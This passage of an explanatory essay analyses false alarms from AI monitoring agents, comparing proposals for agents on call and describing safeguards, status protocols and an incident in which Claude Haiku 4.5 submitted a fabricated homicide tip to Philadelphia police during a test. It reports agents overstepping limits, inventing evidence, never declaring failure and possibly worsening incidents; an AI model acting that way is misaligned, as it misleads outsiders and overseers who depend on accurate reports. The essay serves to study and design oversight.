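Students whose alarm often sounded falsely did worse than students with no alarm. When a true alarm sounded, they took about four times as long to respond as students with the perfect alarm, probably because they checked the gauge first. They also followed the target less accurately while the alarm was silent. This alarm never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge until it sounded. False alarms therefore reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance.

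Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may lower trust in the whole device because people notice them more easily than misses. *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), a doctoral dissertation, also argues that false alarms reduce compliance by reducing trust. Other experimenters have found that misses reduce compliance too, though less than false alarms do, so it is not settled how clearly the effects of the two kinds of error can be separated.

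The false-alarm group's alarm had a precision of 56% (40 of 72 alarms were correct), compared with 3% in the half-hourly example. An owner who receives about 32 false alarms for each real one would probably lose trust faster. But the groups were small, the alarm was a synthesised voice saying "one", and the students knew in advance which kind of error to expect. An AI agent sends an explanation with its alarm, which could help the owner dismiss a false one quickly or make a false one more convincing.

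The students also saw after every trial whether their answer had been right, so they learned about each miss within 30 seconds. An owner may learn about one after two months, as Wei Wu did with the failed backups, or never. In practice, then, false alarms may damage trust even more, relative to misses, than they did in the experiment. That doesn't make them the more harmful error, because a miss that nobody discovers can do harm without reducing trust.

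### Should an agent respond first?

An alarm with a precision of 3% can still be worth investigating. Looking into it makes sense if

precision × loss from ignoring a real fault > cost of investigating

If an alarm has a 3% chance of being real, checking it is worthwhile when ignoring a real fault would lose more than about 33 times as much work as the check takes. For a ten-minute check, that threshold is about five and a half hours of work.

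A repair has to meet a stricter condition because it can damage a healthy system:

precision × benefit if the fault is real > (1 − precision) × harm if it is not

At a precision of 37%, the benefit has to be at least 1.7 times the harm. Restarting a web server might qualify, since it interrupts service for only a few seconds. Restoring a database from yesterday's backup might not, because on a healthy system it would erase today's orders.

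In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Boris Tane (2026) proposes that agents investigate alerts and fix the problems behind them. Software companies usually have engineers take turns "on call", and monitoring software sends an urgent message, or page, to whoever is on duty. Tane argues that companies limit the number of alerts because engineers' attention is scarce, and that agents remove this limit. A team that might now run about fifty checks would run thousands. An agent would examine each alert, close the false ones with its reasoning attached, and fix what it can. It would page an engineer only when it can't solve a problem, and would include the evidence it has collected. Tane has founded a company, Polylane, on this idea.

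The proposal lowers the base rate, the share of checks where there is a real fault. If a team goes from fifty checks to five thousand and most of the new ones watch for things that rarely matter, false alarms could multiply a hundredfold while the number of real faults covered rises only slightly. Tane relies on the agent to filter out the false alarms, so the agent is the second check in the calculation. It can do this well if ordinary code raises the alerts and the agent collects fresh evidence, but it will do worse if it also raises the alerts it reviews.

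Tane suggests a two-week trial in which an agent investigates the team's noisiest alert and the team counts how often an engineer reaches a conclusion that the agent didn't. This is an easy and sensible start, but nearly all alarms from a noisy alert are false. At a precision of 3%, an agent that closed every alarm without investigating them would agree with the engineer 97% of the time. Two weeks may not include any real faults, so the team would need to plant some to find out whether the agent recognises them.

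Lorin Hochstein, who writes about failures in complex software, replied the next day in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). Hochstein expects some teams to adopt Tane's idea and agents to fix many problems, but warns that in a complicated failure, the agents' repairs could make things worse before any engineer joins. The engineers would then have to understand the original fault and everything the agents had done, possibly while the agents were still making changes.

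Hochstein compares such agents to automatic control systems and cites the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. In those crashes, flight software had the authority to act on a false alarm caused by a wrong sensor reading, and it repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. At a precision of 37%, about five of every eight alarms are false, so a repair agent that acted on every alarm would make more unnecessary repairs than necessary ones.

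Tane and Hochstein disagree largely about whether an agent can tell when a problem is beyond it. Tane assumes that it will then page an engineer, and Hochstein worries that it will keep trying. The stronger desktop agent that Kumar and colleagues tested declared failure in none of its 71 failed tasks, which supports Hochstein's worry, though its instructions discouraged it from declaring failure. Neither Tane nor Hochstein measures how often agents on call make an incident worse. Hochstein's warning is a forecast, based partly on a security incident in which OpenAI's agents pursued their goals in ways their developers had not expected.

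Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an agent with less freedom than Tane proposes. Claude is the first responder when Anthropic's system for testing and releasing code breaks down. Fixed rules raise the alerts, and Claude compares each one with written criteria to decide whether to page the engineer on duty or leave it until morning. A sample rule requires a page if the error rate stays above 2% for more than five minutes outside a planned release. Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. It usually proposes a repair as a code change for an engineer to approve, although a separate agent can turn new features up or down automatically.

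These alerts fire only when a measured value crosses a limit, so Claude can misjudge an alert but can't easily invent one. Its memory is a weaker point, because Claude adds lessons from each incident to a file that it reads before every new investigation. A wrong diagnosis could therefore mislead later ones, as happened in AI Village. Claude wrote one useful entry, "query the data first, then theorize", after an engineer drew a conclusion from a settings file. The article promotes an Anthropic product and does not report how many pages were unnecessary or how many real faults Claude left until morning.

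### What the safeguards cost

A safeguard that stops false alarms can also stop true ones. The table shows five safeguards applied to the agent that raises 29 false alarms a month, assuming the confirming script performs as well as the second check described above.

| Safeguard | Effect on false alarms | Cost in missed failures |
|---|---|---|
| The harness attaches logs and commands to every alarm | Still 29, but easier to dismiss | None |
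| A script must confirm an alarm before it goes out | 1 or 2 left | 5% of true alarms |
| Unconfirmed alarms go into a morning summary | 1 or 2 interruptions, the rest in the summary | None, but 5% of true alarms arrive late |
| Separate software reports whether the agent is running | Little change | None, and it reveals checks that never ran |
| The agent may not make repairs or contact outsiders before confirmation | Still 29, but each does less harm | None, but some repairs start later |

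The safest first step is to attach evidence to each alarm. The harness has to do this, because a model that invents a log entry can also quote it. It should attach the relevant part of the log and the commands that the agent ran, which can expose misattributions. The advertising operator needed two minutes to refute the false report about campaign settings. At that pace, refuting 29 false alarms a month would take about an hour. The operator should not block alarms that lack evidence, because some real faults leave none. For example, a backup job that has stopped running writes no log entry.

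A confirming script removes far more false alarms, but it has to reach the system by a different route. A script under the same macOS restriction as Wu's backups could have found nothing wrong and "refuted" a true alarm every day for 60 days. The script therefore needs three possible results: confirmed, refuted and unable to check. Alarms it can't check should still go to the operator.

Even a good script will refute some true alarms, so putting refuted alarms in a daily summary is safer than deleting them. In the example, the summary would collect about 27 false alarms a month and one true alarm about every 22 months, and few people would read it carefully for that long. The operator could find out sooner whether the script holds back true alarms by planting a fault now and then.

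Some alarms concern the agent itself, such as a claim that it has lost its connection. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for software to report an agent's condition to a status server. The October draft has not been adopted as a standard. In OpenClaw, a "heartbeat" is a check carried out by a model, but in ASP it is a small signal that the agent's process is running. Each agent declares how often it will send one. If the server receives none for 2.5 times that interval, it marks the agent "unreachable", so an agent due to send a signal every ten seconds is marked after 25 seconds without one.

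A process can keep sending heartbeats after its work has stopped, so an agent can also send a counter that rises with each completed step, such as a model call. If the counter stays the same for too long during an active task, the server marks the agent "stalled". Time spent waiting for a person's approval doesn't count toward that limit. Other programs can also report on the agent. If the agent reports that it is healthy but another program reports that calls to it keep timing out, the server shows both reports.

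For scheduled checks, ASP would mainly help to explain why an agent has gone silent, because it could show that the agent had stopped or got stuck. But an agent that exists only during its half-hourly run can't send heartbeats between runs. Gosmar and colleagues recommend that a program that keeps running, such as the one that starts the agent, report on its behalf.

ASP can raise false alarms of its own. A network fault can make a working agent look unreachable, and a short time limit can make a slow task look stalled. ASP also covers only the agent, not the systems the agent watches, so it can't confirm that a backup failed. The agent itself can send some of ASP's health reports, including "dependency-down" for a tool that doesn't respond. An agent that mistakes its own error for a broken tool could therefore send a false "dependency-down" report.

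### When a false report reaches outsiders

An owner who receives a false alarm can usually check the system, but people outside the organisation generally can't, and they may not know that an AI agent wrote the message. An incident in Philadelphia illustrates this problem, although it arose from an exercise in using websites rather than from monitoring.

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was taking a test that required it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), one page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reproduces the message, in which the model claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the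 page, although the page contained no description. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

The police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic did not discover the submission until 28 September and notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). For 81 days the police had a false statement in their records and no way of knowing where it came from. They called the delay in detecting and reporting the submission unacceptable.

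According to Anthropic, the model seems to have been producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone. Its intent matters for judging the model, but the police would have received the same message either way. A monitoring agent that believed its own false alarm could do similar harm by reporting a break-in to the police or accusing a supplier of fraud. The vending machine agent that wrote to the FBI was running in a simulation.

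Bot Mutiny reports that the model's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. They did not forbid submitting forms. A list of permitted recipients is safer than a list of forbidden actions, which covers only what its writer thought of, especially if the harness enforces the list by blocking messages to anyone else. Anthropic went further by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

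An owner who applies such a limit to a monitoring agent still receives every alarm, so the limit doesn't cause the owner to miss more failures, but it can delay the response. If a real attack begins at 3 a.m., the agent must wait for the owner to wake up before it can ask the hosting company to disconnect the server. The owner could reduce the delay by approving that one request in advance, with fixed wording, and letting the harness send it only after a separate script has confirmed the attack.
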